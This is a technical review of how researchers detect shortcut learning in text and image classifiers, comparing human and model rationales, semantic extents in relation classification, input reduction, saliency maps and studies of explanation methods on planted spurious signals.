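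The NBC example would be a "sufficient subset" if the model's answer is correct. A picture of a dog that the classifier recognises from the dog's face would also be one, and that is a sensible way to recognise a dog. The category contains both harmless cases and some of the shortcuts that matter most in relation classification. To tell them apart, someone has to check which words are missing from the model's span. Sorting the examples first makes this easier because it narrows the search to one group.

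### Gendered words in biographies

A model's span can also contain a suspicious word that barely affects its overlap with the human rationale. Eberle and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to identify five medical occupations from biographies. In their data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. Three annotators marked words in each of 100 biographies, and their rationales contained no gendered words. The models' five highest-scoring words sometimes included gendered words, most often for GPT-2.

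High overlap scores can hide a possible shortcut. Suppose a person and a model each select eight words from a nurse's biography as evidence for its label, and seven of them match. If the model's eighth word is "she", the IoU is 7/9, or 0.78, and F1 is 0.875, which most readers would take as signs of a well-behaved model. A list of the unmatched words would identify "she" as a word to investigate, although an attribution score does not prove that the model needs it.

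Eberle and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people explain a label by contrasting it with another. They therefore also scored each word by its effect on the difference between two labels' scores. This changed the models' agreement with people little, with kappas differing by no more than 0.06 in most cases.

They also compared highlighting with eye movements on film reviews. The words people marked agreed more with RoBERTa's top words (kappa 0.46) than with the words readers looked at longest (kappa 0.31). Some of this difference may arise because the readers and annotators were different people, and because reading involves looking at many words unrelated to sentiment. Even so, a kappa of 0.46 doesn't show that the classifier processes a review roughly as a person does.

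### Word-level evidence in DocRED

Chen and colleagues compared their human-annotated evidence with the words that integrated gradients ranked highest for five relation extraction systems. In one text, people inferred the gymnast Věra Čáslavská's citizenship from "their nation", while the model's top words included her name. Entity names and punctuation, especially full stops, ranked high throughout.

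All five systems had overlap scores below 10%, which Chen and colleagues take as proof that the models do not understand the documents as people do. Their score is a version of average precision that divides by $K$, the number of top-ranked words considered, instead of by the number of human-marked words, so the meaning of a low score depends on $K$. If $K = 1$, fewer than one in ten of the top-ranked words belonged to the human evidence, which is a serious mismatch. But people marked only about 3.8 words per relation, so at $K = 50$ even a perfect ranking would score about 3.8/50, or 7.6%, and a score below 10% would mean very little.

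Changing the text gave clearer evidence. When Chen and colleagues masked all the human evidence, six systems still predicted 79% to 89% of the relations they had predicted before. When they replaced an evidence word with its antonym or added "not" after a form of "be", 90% to 95% of the predictions stayed the same. Automatic antonyms may not always reverse a relation, so the masking result is more reliable. In a separate test, using only the names of the two entities gave an F1 score of 53%, about 85% of the score with the full document.

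Chen and colleagues also argue that their overlap score predicts robustness, because it ranks the systems in the same order as the masking and antonym tests do. This is weak evidence, because they compared only five systems and the top two differed by just 0.04 percentage points on the antonym test.

### Variation among readers and among models

Most of these comparisons use one model and one combined human rationale per text. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much people differ from one another and how much models trained the same way differ. The task was to decide whether the opening of a French newspaper article came from a news report or an opinion piece.

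Researchers fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa with 110 million parameters, 100 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed. For each model, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the words in ten test texts. Up to 42 people, mostly journalism students, labelled the same texts and highlighted words in three colours to show each word's importance. The ten texts came from a set that all the students had classified the same way, so people probably disagree more on ordinary articles.

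To measure agreement within a group, Bogaert and colleagues correlate each explanation with the average of all the others, then take the mean of these correlations:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \text{corr}\left(a_s,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t \ne s} a_t\right)$$

Here $a_s$ is the list of word scores from person or model $s$, and $m$ is the size of the group. Leaving each explanation out of the average avoids the inflation in the e-SNLI figure.

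People agreed more than models did about the single most important word, but models agreed more across all words, with average scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for news texts and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion texts. These scores are higher than the correlations between individual pairs would be. In a large group whose explanations have a similar spread, the score is roughly the square root of the average correlation between two explanations, so a score of 0.45 means a correlation of about 0.2 between two models that differ only in their random seed.

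The models could also disagree about a label that people agreed on. All 42 readers recognised one text as an opinion piece, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. The highest-scoring words for those 57 models hardly overlapped with those for the other 43.

Bogaert and colleagues then rounded the models' scores to the four levels available to the human annotators, which made agreement among the models more similar to agreement among people. The two groups could still have marked different words, because agreement was measured within each group. The researchers also caution that rounding creates ties, which can raise a correlation by themselves.

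The study's title refers to the models as LLMs, but CamemBERT is far smaller than current generative models. Bogaert and colleagues suggest asking these larger models to mark the important words, and note that their answers would vary between runs. Those marks would be closer to a human rationale than to a decision region, since they would not show whether the marked words determine the model's label.

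### Comparing the gap with the variation

An overlap of 0.5 between a person and a model means little until it is clear how much two people overlap, and how much two equally trained models do. One simple measure of the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{o_{HH} + o_{MM}}{2} - o_{HM}$$

where $o_{HH}$ is the average overlap between two people, $o_{MM}$ between two models, and $o_{HM}$ between a person and a model. If these are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.50, the gap is 0.10. The model is then almost as close to a typical reader as another reader would be, and the mismatch could easily reflect ordinary differences in how people mark words. If $o_{HM}$ is 0.15, the gap is 0.45, which ordinary variation cannot explain.

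Average overlap can still hide a systematic difference between people and models. Suppose readers of the NBC sentence disagree about whether "at" is necessary, but nearly all of them include "worked" and nearly all the models omit it. The disagreement over "at" lowers $o_{HH}$ and makes the gap look smaller, even though the two groups differ on the most important word. Comparing the shares of people and models that include each word would reveal this difference.

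How much the variation among models matters depends on the claim. To show that fine-tuning on a dataset produces a shortcut, researchers need to find it in several training runs, because a single run may be unusual. A developer about to deploy one classifier needs to know whether that classifier uses the shortcut, even if 99 others would use the verb instead.

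## The semantic-extent experiment

Highlighting words and ranking tokens are different tasks, so part of any mismatch between human and model spans may come from how researchers collected them. Klöser and colleagues reduced this problem by giving people and a model almost the same procedure. Both started with only the two arguments of a relation and received more of the sentence, in the same order, until they settled on a label.

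### The definition

A candidate for the semantic extent is a part of the sentence that contains both arguments. A consistent extension adds words to a candidate without removing any. A candidate is significant for a particular decider if the decider gives it a label that no consistent extension would change. The semantic extent is a significant candidate that would stop being significant if any words were removed.

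For a person, "wife" and "one" are not significant on their own, because adding "are coworkers" changes the answer. "The wife of one of my friends" is not significant either, although it looks so at first, because putting "she pretended to be" in front of it also changes the answer.

Klöser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out a label-changing extension. A program could try every combination of words from the original sentence on a model, but a sentence of 30 tokens with two one-token arguments has $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, candidates. With people the check is impossible, because someone who has read a longer version cannot judge the shorter one afresh.

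In practice, the procedure returns the first candidate at which the decider settles on a label. For the model, it also checks the full sentence, but not the extensions in between. A model could predict "family" from the arguments, switch to "business" when three more words are added, and return to "family" on the full sentence, and the procedure would still report that the arguments were enough.

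### Adding words step by step

The order of the added words depends on a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. An argument's subtree is all the words below it in that tree. The table shows this order for an invented sentence, "I heard that my neighbour's brother once worked for a small airline in Texas", with "brother" and "airline" as the arguments.

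| Semantic class | Words added at this stage | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Only arguments | None | (only "brother" and "airline") |
| Argument subtree | Words that depend on either argument | "my neighbour's", "a small", "in Texas" |
| Verb on the path | Verbs that link the arguments in the tree | "worked" |
| Between the arguments | Remaining words between them | "once", "for" |
| Annotated extent | Rest of the passage that the dataset marks as expressing the relation | None left |
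| All | Everything else | "I heard that" |

The last kind of word added determines the extent's semantic class. An annotator who can answer as soon as "worked" appears has in effect reported needing the verb. Annotators could not pick their own words, so this person's extent also contains "in Texas", which they may not have needed. Klöser and colleagues therefore compare the classes more than the exact words.

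Classes are coarser than words, so comparing classes can hide a mismatch. Chen and colleagues collected word-level evidence for DocRED because its existing annotations marked whole sentences. With sentence-level annotations, the readers' "their nation" and the model's "Věra Čáslavská" would have counted as the same evidence, since both phrases come from one sentence. Similarly, two deciders that both stop at "argument subtree" may depend on different words in it.

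The sentences came from ACE 05, a dataset with 18 relation labels. Its annotation guidelines are long, so Klöser and colleagues gave their annotators a summary and built a tool that offered only the three most likely labels for each sentence, according to their own model. Annotators could also use the tool to look up the detailed entity type of each argument, so they often didn't have to search for an unfamiliar organisation or town. They chose a label if they felt sure of it and otherwise asked to see more of the sentence.

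A model cannot report feeling sure, so it needs a different stopping rule. The program first runs the classifier on the whole sentence $s$ and records the label, $l(s)$. It then runs the classifier on each candidate $c$ in turn and stops at the first one for which

$$l(c) = l(s) \quad \text{and} \quad P(l(c) \mid c) > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. Suppose the full sentence gets the label "employment" and $\theta$ is 0.9. If the probability of "employment" is 0.60 for the arguments alone, 0.85 with their subtrees and 0.97 once "worked" appears, the semantic class is "verb on the path". With $\theta$ at 0.5, the program would have stopped at the arguments. A higher threshold can lengthen an extent but never shorten it, so the number of argument-only cases depends partly on this choice.

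### How much text people needed

ACE 05 also records how each sentence words its relation. Klöser and colleagues expected possessives ("his wife"), prepositional phrases and four other kinds of wording to need only the text around the arguments. They expected relations expressed through a verb, and a leftover class called "other", to need more of the sentence. They tested this on 220 sentences, half from each group, with two annotators.

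The annotators' micro F1 scores, which equal accuracy when each sentence gets exactly one label, were 0.85 and 0.78. Their agreement was 0.76 on the relation labels and 0.46 on the six semantic classes. It was 0.67 when "only arguments" and "argument subtree" were merged into one class and the other four into another. It is unclear from the results table whether the agreement figures are corrected for chance. Two annotators choosing randomly among three labels would agree one third of the time.

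An agreement of 0.46 means that one annotator's exact stopping point is a poor predictor of another's. The main finding depends on the two-way split, which is more reliable. Annotators usually needed only the arguments and their subtrees for the wordings that Klöser and colleagues had called local, but they often had to go beyond the subtrees for verbs and "other". The arguments alone were usually not enough in either group.

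Annotators asked for much more text than expected on some local sentences. Klöser and colleagues suspect that these sentences were hard, and that annotators kept asking for text in the hope of finding something useful before giving up. The extents averaged 5.2 tokens for both annotators, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 5.9, which suggests many short extents and a few very long ones. Large subtrees contributed to the long ones, because annotators had to go through all of an argument's dependents before reaching the verb.

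### How much text the model needed

Klöser and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa and evaluated them on the complete test set. The base version had a micro F1 of 0.83 and the large version 0.86, close to the better annotator's 0.85. The macro F1 scores, which count every label equally, were only 0.68 and 0.75. The base model never recognised two of the relations, sports affiliation and ownership.

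The base model's extents looked quite different from the annotators'. The model often predicted its final label from the arguments alone, with a probability above the threshold. The next table compares its performance on those sentences and on the others.

| Test sentences | Mean confidence | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Arguments alone were enough | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
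| More words were needed | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Every word was needed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Klöser and colleagues show the share of argument-only cases in a chart, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If $p$ is that share, the mean confidence for all sentences must satisfy

$$0.94p + 0.82(1-p) = 0.88$$

which gives $p = 0.5$. Allowing for rounding, the share lies somewhere between 42% and 58%. In all of these cases the label from the arguments is the same as the label from the full sentence, so the F1 of 0.86 is also the score of a guess from the arguments. The model could therefore have labelled roughly four in ten test sentences correctly without any of the context.

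The stopping rule partly explains the difference in confidence. It puts a sentence in the argument-only group only if the model is already confident about the fragment, and a model that is confident about two words tends to be confident about the sentence that contains them. The higher F1 is more informative because it means that the arguments in ACE 05 are often good predictors of the label, so a classifier that learns this will do well on the benchmark.

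Klöser and colleagues conclude that people and the model solve the task in fundamentally different ways, and they suggest two causes. The training labels may reward guessing from the arguments, and the classifier has no way to indicate uncertainty. Both causes are plausible, but the extents alone don't establish that the model ignores the rest of the sentence.

### Sufficient arguments and ignored context

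A simple classifier with two labels shows why. Suppose it adds up points for each label: "wife" and "one" together add 3 points to "family", and "are coworkers" adds 4 points to "business". From the arguments alone, the softmax function gives "family" a probability of 0.95. If nothing in "the wife of one of my friends" points to business, the label stays the same and the semantic class is "only arguments". Yet the same classifier correctly labels "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers" as "business", with a probability of 0.73. Its prediction from the arguments changes when the other words provide stronger evidence, much as a person's might.

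In natural language inference, the success of hypothesis-only classifiers had led some researchers to suspect that classifiers given both sentences were ignoring the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this with examples that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers edited the context so that a different label became correct, then tested models trained on the full input. These models could use the new context to override a strong clue in the rest of the input, even though their training data contained annotation artifacts.

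That result does not settle the question for relation classification. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, included models that learn from examples in the prompt, and found that some models relied on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. An argument-only extent is therefore a reason to test whether the model responds to context, as Klöser and colleagues then did.

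### The context-change test

They took sentences from the test set and had ChatGPT rewrite the context so that the relation changed but the text of both arguments stayed the same. Nolano and colleagues' entity replacements do the opposite, changing the names and keeping the rest of the sentence. The rewritten sentences formed two groups, one from originals where the arguments alone had been enough for the base model and one from originals where it had needed more words. Each group had 12 argument pairs and 120 new sentences.

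The model changed its label for 41% of the new sentences in the argument-only group and 84% in the other group. Its mean confidence on the new sentences was 0.88 in the argument-only group and 0.85 in the other, so its confidence was generally no lower in the group where it usually kept its original label.

With only 12 pairs per group, chance might seem a likely explanation. Klöser and colleagues report spreads of 0.31 and 0.20 around the two averages. These are too small to be standard deviations of single yes-or-no results, which would be about 0.49 and 0.37, so they presumably describe variation between pairs. On that reading, the difference between the groups is about four standard errors:

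$$\frac{0.84 - 0.41}{\sqrt{0.31^2/12 + 0.20^2/12}} \approx 4.0$$

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The spread of 0.31 is also about twice what ten sentences per pair would produce if every pair had the same 41% chance of a change. The model must be much more likely to keep its original label for some argument pairs than for others, and for some pairs it evidently does use the context. This fits the NLI results. Even among sentences selected because the arguments were enough, the model often responded when the context changed.

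A larger problem is that the test counts any changed label as correct. A program that chose one of the 18 labels at random for each new sentence would differ from its original answer 17 times out of 18 and score 94%, better than RoBERTa in either group. The 84% therefore does not measure accuracy. It may include many sentences where the model switched from the old label to another wrong one, especially as this group had lower initial confidence and contains sentences whose label depended on every word, so that almost any edit would change the model's answer.

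The 41% is easier to interpret because it is an upper limit on the model's accuracy on the rewritten sentences, assuming that every original label was right and every rewritten sentence expresses a new relation. Under the same assumptions, the model gave each of the other 59% a label that fit only the original sentence.

It is uncertain whether ChatGPT changed the relation every time, because Klöser and colleagues report no human labels for the new sentences. If a rewritten sentence still expressed the original relation, the classifier was right to keep the label, but the test counted this as a failure. This could have happened more often in the argument-only group, where the arguments strongly suggest one relation. For example, it is easy to write a sentence that gives a lawyer and a bank a new relation, but much harder to do so for Baghdad and Iraq. This problem would explain the whole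 gap only if about half of the rewrites in the argument-only group failed to change the relation and nearly all of those in the other group succeeded. That seems unlikely, but a few hours of checking by hand would have settled the question.

### Unequal conditions for people and the model

The annotators' and model's F1 scores are hard to compare because the annotators chose among the model's three most likely labels, while the model chose among all 18. An annotator guessing at random has a one-in-three chance of being right if the correct label is among the three, and no chance if it isn't.

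The preselection does not explain why people needed more text. Anyone who can pick the right label out of 18 from the arguments alone can also pick it out of three that include it, so the shorter list should have let annotators stop earlier. Being able to look up entity types should have had the same effect. Annotators still asked for context, so the study probably understates how much more text people need.

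The stopping rules have the opposite effect. Annotators could ask for more text whenever they had doubts, and doing so took little time. The classifier had to label every fragment, and the program counted a fragment as sufficient if its label matched the final one and had a high enough probability. Suppose a person who sees only the arguments of 100 sentences would guess the right label for 60 but is certain about only five. The annotation tool would record five argument-only extents. An equally accurate model that assigned high probabilities to its guesses could have 60.

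A fairer procedure would ask people for their best guess and their confidence at every step. Researchers could then apply the model's rule to find each person's extent. Alternatively, they could train the model with an option to ask for more text. Klöser and colleagues recognise that the lack of this option may cause overconfident decisions, but their experiment can't show how much of the gap it explains.

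Forced answers are still common in relation extraction. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) prompts language models for "the relation type that holds between the two mentioned entities", and one version of the prompt requires the model to choose exactly one label from a list. Anyone who used such a prompt to find semantic extents would get a label even when the model was shown only the two arguments, whether or not it would have waited for the rest of the sentence if given the option.

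The human and model results also come from different sets of sentences. The annotators saw 220 sentences, half of them with verbal or "other" wording, while the model processed the whole test set in its natural proportions. Klöser and colleagues chart the semantic classes separately for each kind of wording, which removes much of this difference. The difference still affects the F1 scores, which they use to claim that the model does the task about as well as people do. They could have run the model on the same 220 sentences without any new annotation.

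An earlier study, *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), used a matched design to examine a model that decides whether a table supports or contradicts a statement. The researchers deleted one row at a time and counted a row as evidence the model used if removing it changed the prediction. They then compared these rows with the rows people had marked as relevant in the same 4,600 pairs of tables and statements.

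The model answered 70% of the pairs correctly, but it both answered correctly and used all the relevant rows in only 21%. In 52% of the pairs, either no rows affected the model's answer or only irrelevant ones did. Such cases made up less than 2% of the human annotations. Deleting one row at a time misses evidence that appears twice in a table, so the model may have used somewhat more evidence than this test detected. However, a different selection of examples or a shorter list of labels cannot explain this result, though they might explain parts of the semantic-extent comparison.

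### What the starting point leaves out

Every semantic extent contains the arguments, which limits the shortcuts that the procedure can find. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) gives an example of the reverse error. A language model said that two sentences expressed the same relation because both contained wording like "known as", although the marked entities in one of them did not fit that relation. If a classifier labelled sentences this way, its extents would contain the arguments and "known as", just as a careful reader's would, so the procedure would not show that the classifier had ignored which entities it was relating.

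Klöser and colleagues acknowledge that there may be shortcuts they did not look for. For example, they note that many ACE 05 texts describe the war in Iraq from an American perspective, so the classifier may have learned to associate certain relations with people and organisations from particular countries. An argument-only extent could result from this, but the method does not reveal what the model has learned about the arguments. It would produce the same result if the model had memorised a name, recognised an entity type or learned that wives usually appear in family relations.

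### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with new annotators, another dataset or a newer model. A repeat would be fairly easy because the annotation tool and the code are public. It would also be useful, since the human results depend on two people, and the context-change results depend on 24 argument pairs and one version of RoBERTa.

The closest independent support comes from Chen and colleagues, who masked all the words that people used as evidence in documents and found that relation extraction systems still made most of the same predictions. Their data, systems and annotators were different, so their study makes the general finding more credible but does not confirm any of the numbers from ACE 05.

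Other researchers diagnose relation classifiers differently. In *What's wrong with your model?*, Bassignana, van der Goot and Plank start from the hard cases a classifier gets wrong and use them to decide what to improve. Error analysis would miss most of the sentences that worried Klöser and colleagues, because the model labelled 86% of its argument-only cases correctly. In *XCrowd*, Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux combine explanations with crowdsourcing because, they argue, explanations show what a model has learned but not what it has failed to learn. Semantic extents also need people to reveal what the model missed. The model's extent can show that it decided without the verb, and the annotators' extents show that the verb was needed.

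### Input reduction on the same model

Klöser and colleagues also applied input reduction with beam search to their classifier, and they call the result a reductive semantic extent. If the arguments alone are enough to produce the label, input reduction could in principle remove everything else, and the two methods would then agree.

Sentences shortened by input reduction kept more tokens on average than the extents built up from the arguments, and hardly any were reduced to the arguments alone. A developer using only input reduction would have seen sentence fragments of varying length and would probably not have noticed that, for about half of the test set, the two argument mentions were enough for the model to make its prediction.

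## Why saliency maps and input reductions miss shortcuts

Input reduction starts with the full text and removes words, but it may get stuck well before only the arguments are left. The remaining words can then be exactly the ones a person would choose.

### Searches that stop too early

Suppose a classifier labels "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment" as "employment". The table gives invented predictions for this sentence and some of its fragments.

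| Words left | Predicted label | Probability of "employment" |
|---|---|---|
| He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment | employment | 0.97 |
| He worked at NBC Entertainment | employment | 0.95 |
| worked at NBC Entertainment | location | 0.38 |
| He at NBC Entertainment | location | 0.22 |
| He worked NBC Entertainment | ownership | 0.31 |
| He worked at Entertainment | location | 0.35 |
| He worked at NBC | location | 0.41 |
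| He NBC Entertainment | employment | 0.91 |

Basic input reduction, which always removes the lowest-scoring word, might first delete "had" and "previously", leaving "He worked at NBC Entertainment". Deleting any one of these five words changes the label, so the search stops and returns all five. The two arguments alone, "He" and "NBC Entertainment", would have produced the same label with a probability of 0.91, but the search can't reach them because it would have to delete "worked" and "at" one at a time.

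A person also needs these five words. Klöser and colleagues use this sentence to illustrate the human semantic extent, and their span contains the same words except for the tense of the verb. An auditor who compared the two spans would find perfect overlap and no sign of a shortcut.

Leave-one-out scores would be just as reassuring. Removing "worked" from the five words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.22, so "worked" has the highest score, 0.73. "At" is second with 0.64. These scores correctly measure the effect of deleting each word alone, but they do not show that the classifier would give the same label with both words deleted.

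The search can get stuck in this way only if adding a word to a sufficient fragment can change its label. If adding words never changed the label, and a set of words $S$ contained a smaller sufficient set $T$, then removing any word of $S$ outside $T$ would leave a set that still contains $T$, so the label would hold and the search would continue. In the invented classifier, adding "at" to the arguments does change the label, to "location". Real classifiers can also behave this way. Carter and colleagues saw probabilities fall below their threshold and recover as they masked more tokens.

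Beam search can avoid the obstacle if it leaves the basic path early enough. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, the search can remove any of the four lowest-scoring words from a seven-word text, any of the three lowest from six words, either of the two lowest from five, and only the lowest from four or fewer. If "worked" is among the four lowest at the start, the search can try "He had previously at NBC Entertainment" and may reach the arguments, provided every intermediate fragment keeps the label. If "worked" stays among the three highest-scoring words, the search cannot remove it at any of these lengths.

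The semantic-extent procedure begins by checking the arguments alone, which takes one run. In this example it would make the opposite mistake and stop at the arguments, even though adding "at" changes the label.

Early stopping could explain why input reduction left more words than the semantic extents on ACE 05, but Klöser and colleagues do not report where the individual searches got stuck, so this is a guess. Only the semantic extents had to pass a confidence threshold, which by itself would have made the reductions shorter, so the threshold cannot explain the difference.

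### Fragments unlike the training data

A classifier has to label even an ungrammatical fragment like "He NBC Entertainment", but that label may reveal little about how it treats ordinary sentences.

In a question-answering example from Feng and colleagues, a passage described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient-based importance score, so input reduction removed it first. No reader could then tell which team the question meant, but the system kept its answer, and its confidence stayed at about 0.9 even when only "Where did practice Super?" remained.

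They call such inputs rubbish examples, a term from image research, where networks sometimes label pure noise with high confidence. A person would say the input belongs to no class. But the example does not show that the system ignores team names in complete questions. The system might well have answered differently if the full question had named the Panthers.

Klöser and colleagues also doubt that ungrammatical reductions should be treated as decision patterns. They add words in a grammatical order to keep their own fragments as meaningful as possible. But their main finding depends on their first fragment, which contains only the arguments and is the least natural. Their context-change test is more convincing on this point because ChatGPT rewrote whole sentences.

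Unfamiliar input can also hide a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the arguments in complete sentences might give a different label when given the arguments alone, because it wasn't trained on such short texts. The semantic-extent procedure would then keep adding words, making it look as if the classifier needed them.

### Highlights that look reasonable

A saliency map shows a text's attribution scores as highlights, usually with darker colours for higher scores. In relation classification, readers expect the arguments to stand out because the task is to classify the relation between them. A map that highlights "NBC Entertainment" strongly and "worked" weakly would not look suspicious, whether or not the classifier's prediction depends on the verb.

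The problem becomes visible only over many sentences. The verb may get a low score in one map because the names in that sentence happen to be informative. That explanation is much less likely if the verb gets a low score in nine out of ten sentences whose relation depends on it. Klöser and colleagues found their pattern by counting semantic classes across a whole test set, and individual extents would have revealed far less.

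Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, look for dataset-wide rules directly. Their program first finds word sequences that occur often in the training texts, allowing gaps between the words. It then measures how closely each sequence $s$ goes with a predicted label $y$, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(s;y) = \frac{\log \frac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s,y)}$$

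The score is 0 when a sequence and a predicted label are independent and 1 when neither occurs without the other. Suppose a sequence occurs in 200 of 10,000 reviews, the classifier calls all 200 negative, and it calls half of all reviews negative. The score is $\log 2 / -\log 0.02$, or about 0.18, because most negative predictions occur without the sequence. A rare sequence can therefore predict the label perfectly and still get a low score, so a strict cut-off would miss it.

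The program then inserts each remaining sequence into other neutral contexts, where the classifier gives both labels a probability near one half. It keeps a rule if the prediction usually matches it. For example, Zhang and colleagues list a rule that "because he's" leads to a negative prediction, although the phrase expresses no opinion. They also planted shortcuts in the training data of MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, and report that the method found all of them.

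This test is easy to pass because the contexts are neutral. When the rest of the text is balanced, a slight push toward one label is enough to decide the prediction, but clear evidence in an ordinary review might outweigh that push. The rules also include sequences like "the best movie", which a sentiment classifier has good reason to use, so a person still has to decide which rules are spurious.

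In relation classification, a classifier may learn the general rule that a person mentioned with a company is probably its employee. A search for frequent word sequences would miss this rule if each pair, such as "He" and "NBC Entertainment", occurred only once in the dataset, unless someone first replaced the words with their types, "person" and "company".

### Shortcuts without a span

A classifier may also rely on a property spread across many words, such as the Shakespearean or formal style that Zhou and colleagues planted as shortcuts. Suppose it labels a review positive with a score of 0.90. Forty slightly archaic words contribute 0.02 each, and "superb" contributes 0.10. Style accounts for 0.80 of the total, but "superb" is the darkest word on the saliency map, so a reader would probably conclude that the classifier relied on the praise.

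Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested saliency methods on shortcuts they had planted in text. They chose shortcuts of one or two words because saliency methods score words. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. Shortcuts based on word overlap have the same problem, since the highlights might cover the right words without showing that the classifier compares two sentences.

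This argument is sound, but Bastings and colleagues did not test it with a style shortcut. The closest experiments use images, where a blurred background or faint noise affects many pixels, much as style affects many words.

### Auditors who do not know what to look for

Demonstrations of saliency maps usually begin with a shortcut the researchers already know about. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. All of its experiments used images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for detecting arthritis, and photographs for identifying dog breeds.

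They planted three signals in the training data (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background), each linked to one class. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that it had not assigned to the linked class. If more than 85% of these images moved into that class, they counted the network as a shortcut model. For a clean model, the figure had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

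The researchers then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. They call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for integrated gradients. Its "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
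| Shortcut and clean models on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Shortcut and clean models on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The first row shows that the maps partly pick out a visible tag when an auditor knows to examine tagged images. The last row measures false alarms. For dogs, the clean model's map was almost as similar to the ideal map (0.77) as the shortcut model's map (0.79). With plain gradients, the clean model's map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily blame a network that did not use it. With the blurred background, no saliency method reliably revealed the shortcut.

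The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and examines only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut in this case. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own standard, so the maps from the two models did differ. But an auditor normally has no clean model for comparison, and two clean models might differ just as much.

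They also tested two other explanation methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined. It detected the tag and stripes when researchers tested for them but had trouble with the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. If the user had not defined the planted signal as a concept, the results for other concepts did not distinguish shortcut models from clean ones. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They retrieved more images with the signal for shortcut models than for clean ones, but only if the auditor started from an image that contained it.

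200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, uninformed | Clean, informed | Shortcut, uninformed | Shortcut, informed |
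|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not reject the shortcut model with any of the explanations. Only participants who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV gave it a median rating below the midpoint. Saliency maps did make uninformed participants more doubtful of the shortcut model, which they rated 3, compared with 4 for the clean model.

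### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain useful information that people cannot see. They replaced the human auditor with a second classifier, which labeled each explanation as coming from a shortcut model or a clean one. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

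The idea comes from information theory. If shortcut and clean models are equally common, the lowest possible average loss for the second classifier, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers often fell short of the best possible loss.

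The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each one, the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a second classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind.

| Explanation and dataset | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
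| Integrated gradients, dSprites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Influential training images, dSprites | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Extracted concepts, dSprites | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, 3dshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images, 3dshapes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts, 3dshapes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost perfect even with saliency maps for images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing unusual in those maps.

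Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in Adebayo and colleagues' measures. They built an ideal saliency method, which highlighted exactly the right area, and a random one. When they compared the shortcut model's maps with the correct map, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the random one 0.965. The second classifier's accuracy was 82% with the ideal maps and 51% with the random ones. A useless map can therefore get a high similarity score, which is a reason to be careful with Adebayo and colleagues' figures, though this weakness does not affect their study of human users.

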